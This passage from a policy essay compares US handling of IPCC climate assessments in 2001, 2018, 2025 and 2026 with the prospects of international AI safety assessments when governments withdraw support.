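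The example also assumes that racing brings the same gain of 1 whether or not the rival races. In reality, two racers might cancel out each other's advantage, which would make restraint more attractive. A state that fell behind might also lose more than it does in the example, making restraint less attractive. That larger loss would give a rival a reason to exaggerate the danger, which is the realists' main worry and which the example leaves out.

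The calculation also assumes that the report deserves full trust. If its evidence deserved only the lower weight the doubter gave it, the other state was credulous. Publicity can't fix this, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* point out, an announcement produces common knowledge only if it is true, and otherwise at best a common belief. Two rivals could therefore cooperate because of a false alarm and needlessly give up the gains from racing.

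Finally, each state in the example has a single set of beliefs. The American government has a White House technology adviser who objects to global governance, a Treasury secretary who wants to compare testing methods with China, and testers whose results may never reach either of them. A Chinese official would have to guess what each of them believes and which of them will decide.

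## What happened when the United States discounted joint assessments of climate change?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) kept working each time an American administration doubted or avoided it. American doubts in 2001 changed little at the IPCC. American objections in 2018 helped prevent other governments from securing an agreed text on the findings of a major report, and since February 2025 the United States' absence has deprived the IPCC of money, staff and American participation in its meetings. The IPCC's experience is the closest long precedent for the AI assessments, but an imperfect one, because far fewer people can test an unreleased AI model than can measure the air.

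Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and 195 countries now belong to it. The IPCC does no research of its own, and its volunteer authors review published studies. Governments then approve each summary for policymakers line by line. The IPCC completed six full assessments between 1990 and 2023, according to *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a series on UN environmental talks.

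### A second opinion in 2001

In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for industrialised countries. One of his reasons was "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge", according to the Heritage Foundation's *Administration Speaks with Forked Tongue on Global Warming* (2002). The IPCC published its third assessment in 2001.

On 11 May 2001, two White House aides asked the president of the National Academy of Sciences where climate science was most and least certain, and whether the IPCC's summaries differed in substance from its full reports. Some people suspected that governments had altered the science while negotiating the summaries. The National Research Council's *Climate Change Science* (2001) reprints the aides' letter.

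The Academy replied in less than a month and paid for the study itself. Its committee of 11 scientists examined the IPCC's volume on the physical science and found it "scientifically credible" and much like what a group of only American scientists would have written. The summary's conclusions matched the full text, but the summary included less about the reasons for uncertainty, so a reader might think the science was "settled". Some changes to the full text followed negotiations with governments, but the convening lead authors consented to all of them, and most were minor. The committee worried that the IPCC would look less independent if governments sent representatives tied to fixed positions.

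In *Remarks on Global Climate Change*, delivered on 11 June, Bush (2001) cited the Academy's view that human activity had caused much of the rise in greenhouse gases. He then listed what scientists did not know, including how much natural fluctuations had contributed to warming. He left out the Academy committee's judgment that the warming of recent decades was "likely mostly due to human activities". The committee had qualified that judgment by saying that natural variability might account for a significant part of the warming.

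He rejected Kyoto again in the same speech, now stressing the cost to American workers and consumers and the exemption of China and India. He kept his policy even after an answer that removed much of the scientific doubt, which suggests that the doubt had never been decisive.

Little of the assessment work stopped. Bush promised to increase spending on climate research. He said the United States had spent $18 billion on it since 1990, three times as much as any other country. The main loss was American participation in Kyoto, and disbelief in the IPCC only partly explains it. A year later, his administration sent the UN a report that blamed human activities for climate change. The Heritage Foundation commentary criticized this as an "about-face" that no scientific breakthrough had justified.

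The Academy's answer did not end the argument at home either. *Climate change belly flop*, an editorial in the trade journal Oil & Gas Journal, objected that the answer's opening sentences were "unqualified assertions". But foreign governments could now read what leading American scientists thought of the IPCC and compare it with what the president was willing to repeat.

### "Welcome" or "note" in 2018

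The special report *Global Warming of 1.5°C* concluded that the world could still limit warming to that level, but only with "unprecedented" transitions throughout society. Governments at the IPCC accepted the report and approved its summary in October 2018.

Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, governments disagreed over whether to "welcome" the report or just "note" it, as the chair of the conference's scientific advisory body had done in a draft text. The Maldives, speaking for small island states, wanted to "welcome" it. Dozens of countries agreed, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait did not.

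REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018), a post on a campaign blog, transcribes the session of 8 December. The American delegate thanked the authors, accepted the chair's draft, and then repeated what the United States had told the IPCC in October, that accepting the report "does not imply endorsement of the specific findings". The State Department said it would not welcome the report because that "would denote endorsement", according to *200 countries in climate summit ‘welcome’ scientific report*. Russia's delegate also praised the authors but saw no need to welcome their report, while Saudi Arabia's delegate mostly complained about procedure.

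The American statement shows a weakness in using line-by-line approval to learn what other governments accept. The United States belonged to the body that approved the summary, then denied that this approval committed it to the findings. The events at Katowice suggest that adding line-by-line approval to the AI assessments would not force a reluctant government to reveal what it believes.

After more than an hour of talks, the chair proposed welcoming "the efforts of the IPCC experts" instead. REDD-Monitor's transcript shows no objection from any of the four. The report's supporters were partly responsible for the failure to agree on a text, because the EU, Colombia, the Maldives and Ethiopia rejected the compromise as too weak. The subject moved to the next session, in June 2019.

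A week later the full conference welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited governments to use the information in their negotiations, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–15 December 2018* (2018). But negotiators had removed a passage summarising the main findings, according to C2ES's *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Katowice*. Every government could still cite the IPCC report, but they lost a negotiated text stating its findings, which would have been fairly close to a shared baseline.

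### The missing delegation in 2025

In February 2025, the Trump administration stopped American officials from attending an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, China. The United States had never missed an IPCC session before. Axios' *U.S. to pull delegation from UN climate science meeting* (2025) reported that NASA had also ended its contract for the staff who supported the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions. Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and a co-chair of that group, also had to miss the meeting, according to Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting*.

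The support unit had ten staff, nine of them American, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting*. They kept their jobs but could do no IPCC work after 14 February. NASA attributed the decision to guidance to cut "non-essential consulting contracts", according to Reccessary's repost of a Carbon Brief article, *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. That reason is budgetary and does not dispute any finding.

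The other governments carried on without the United States. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*, delegates from 124 countries attended the meeting and agreed on outlines for the three main volumes of the next assessment. They could not agree on when to finish the volumes, but that deadlock had begun in January 2024, so the American absence did not cause it.

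At the opening session, China's climate envoy, Liu Zhenmin, praised the IPCC's influence on the first global stocktake, the review of progress under the Paris Agreement. He also urged the IPCC to pay attention to climate finance, which he called far from sufficient, and no American official was there to argue for other priorities.

American scientists could still be nominated as IPCC authors without their government. Organisations with observer status can also nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected leadership makes the final choice. A group of American universities with that status formed an alliance hosted by the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society. Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025) reported that the alliance formed soon after the US government decided to miss the Hangzhou meeting. AGU's *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens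 critical nomination access* (2025) said that scientists could put themselves forward from 20 March, less than a month before nominations closed.

The alliance nominated 282 people, which seems to have kept American nominations as high as in the previous cycle, during Trump's first administration, judging by Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*. The IPCC chose 46 Americans as authors, fewer than last time, according to *American Scientists Continue To Contribute To Next IPCC Assessment* (hatrack, 2025), a forum repost of the same article. The government's withdrawal may not explain the whole drop, because the IPCC has also been trying to include more countries.

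Calvin kept her position. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said in August 2025 that he saw "no route to her leaving that role", and 15 other American researchers were in her working group of 222 scientists, according to *American Scientists Continue To Contribute To Next IPCC Assessment*. The IPCC therefore kept much of its American expertise but lost the US government's organisational support and money. Officials who spoke to Scientific American expected the loss of the support unit to delay the group's work.

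### The withdrawal of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, Trump made the absence formal with a memorandum directing federal agencies to withdraw the United States from 66 bodies, including the IPCC (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (White House, 2026) counts 31 UN entities and 35 others. It gives one general reason for leaving them, that they operate against American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. The list also includes the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty behind the Katowice talks (McBrien, *Trump Orders U.S. Withdrawal from International Organizations and Treaties*, 2026).

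The memorandum changed less at the IPCC than its wording suggests. AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* points out that the State Department had not nominated experts or paid for authors' travel since February 2025, and that the government had missed both IPCC sessions that year. Trump's order applies to federal agencies, so a professor at an American university can still write a chapter, though a NASA scientist has less freedom to do so.

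The largest loss may come when governments approve the summaries of the IPCC's next series of reports, which Axios expected to be complete by 2029. If American officials stay away, they can't object to a sentence, and nobody can take their silence as acceptance. The other governments might find it easier to agree without them, although Saudi Arabia and Russia, which sided with the United States in Katowice, will still take part.

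The White House defined withdrawal from UN entities as ceasing to participate in or fund them "to the extent permitted by law". A later president could probably undo much of that by sending delegates and money again.

Trump signed the memorandum four weeks before the second International AI Safety Report came out without American backing. The timing adds to the evidence that the refusal to back the report was part of a wider retreat.

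### How similar are climate and AI assessments?

The two kinds of assessment differ most in who holds the evidence. The table compares the IPCC with the two groups that assess AI.

| | Climate: IPCC | AI: Safety Report and UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Published research, built largely on public measurements | Published research, plus companies' tests of their own models |
| Who can repeat the measurements? | Any country with the instruments | Anyone for open-weight models; for the rest, only testers with access |
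| Full reports | Six in 33 years | Two Safety Reports and one preliminary UN report in 18 months |
| Governments' control over the text | They approve summaries line by line | They can comment on Safety Report drafts but approve neither text |
| How can scientists join without their government's help? | A university with observer status nominates them | Bengio picks the Safety Report's writers; UN candidates answer an open call |

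The Academy's committee could check the IPCC's work in a few weeks in 2001 partly because so much of the evidence was open. Chinese scientists who distrusted American measurements could take their own. Scientists had measured carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, when it stood at 315 parts per million, and by 2001 it had reached about 370. Ice cores from Greenland and Antarctica showed roughly 280 before industrialisation. The National Research Council reported that weather stations and ships had recorded warming of 0.4 to 0.8°C over the twentieth century.

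Collecting climate evidence still requires funding. If Bush's figures were right, the United States was by far the largest funder in 2001, and deep cuts to American research would eventually leave the IPCC with less evidence to review. But the existing records would remain, and other countries could continue many of the measurements.

The US government has more control over the evidence on AI than it had over the evidence on climate change. Bengio's team relied on American companies for important findings about hacking and biological weapons, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that it could cut off foreign access to a model within days. No government could have kept British scientists from measuring carbon dioxide. So far American companies have kept contributing to the Safety Report after their government left, much as American universities did with the IPCC. But companies are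 less dependable than universities, because they may stop publishing when the results embarrass them or help a competitor.

Findings about AI also go out of date sooner than findings about climate. The Academy's judgment that people had probably caused most of the recent warming is still useful 25 years later, but the length of the software tasks that AI can complete would grow more than 100-fold in a four-year presidential term if it kept doubling every seven months, the slower of the UN panel's figures. A government that avoids the IPCC for four years might miss one assessment, but if it avoided AI assessment for as long, it would miss several generations of models.

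### Does the precedent reassure?

The IPCC outlasted all these disputes, and American scientists kept contributing. The American government also returned to the IPCC after doubting it. It took part in the 2018 negotiations under Trump, and according to AGU, the State Department nominated authors under every administration before the current one. An official who distrusts Bengio could repeat the best part of the 2001 episode by asking the Academy whether the Safety Report's findings are sound. A public answer would inform China, which can't respond to beliefs that Washington keeps private.

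The evidence for optimism comes mostly from years when American officials still took part in the IPCC. Bush questioned the IPCC and Trump's first administration declined to endorse its findings, but neither withdrew. The current American absence is more comparable to the situation with AI, but it is too recent to show how the IPCC will fare without the United States. The first real test will come when governments approve the IPCC's next summaries.

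Climate diplomacy also gives a reason to expect less from agreement on the evidence. Bush accepted that people had caused much of the rise in greenhouse gases, but he still refused a treaty that exempted China. He could have made the same objection while endorsing the IPCC's entire report. American acceptance of the evidence on AI might likewise do little to slow a race if officials expected China to keep going. Discounting a joint assessment therefore looks less harmful, but only because cooperation was already unlikely.

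There is more reason for optimism about the survival of the AI assessments than about their coverage of the newest models. Bengio's team can recruit American academics without the State Department, as the IPCC did. If American developers stopped publishing their test results, or the US government stopped them from doing so, the team could still test open-weight models but would have no way to measure the most advanced private ones.
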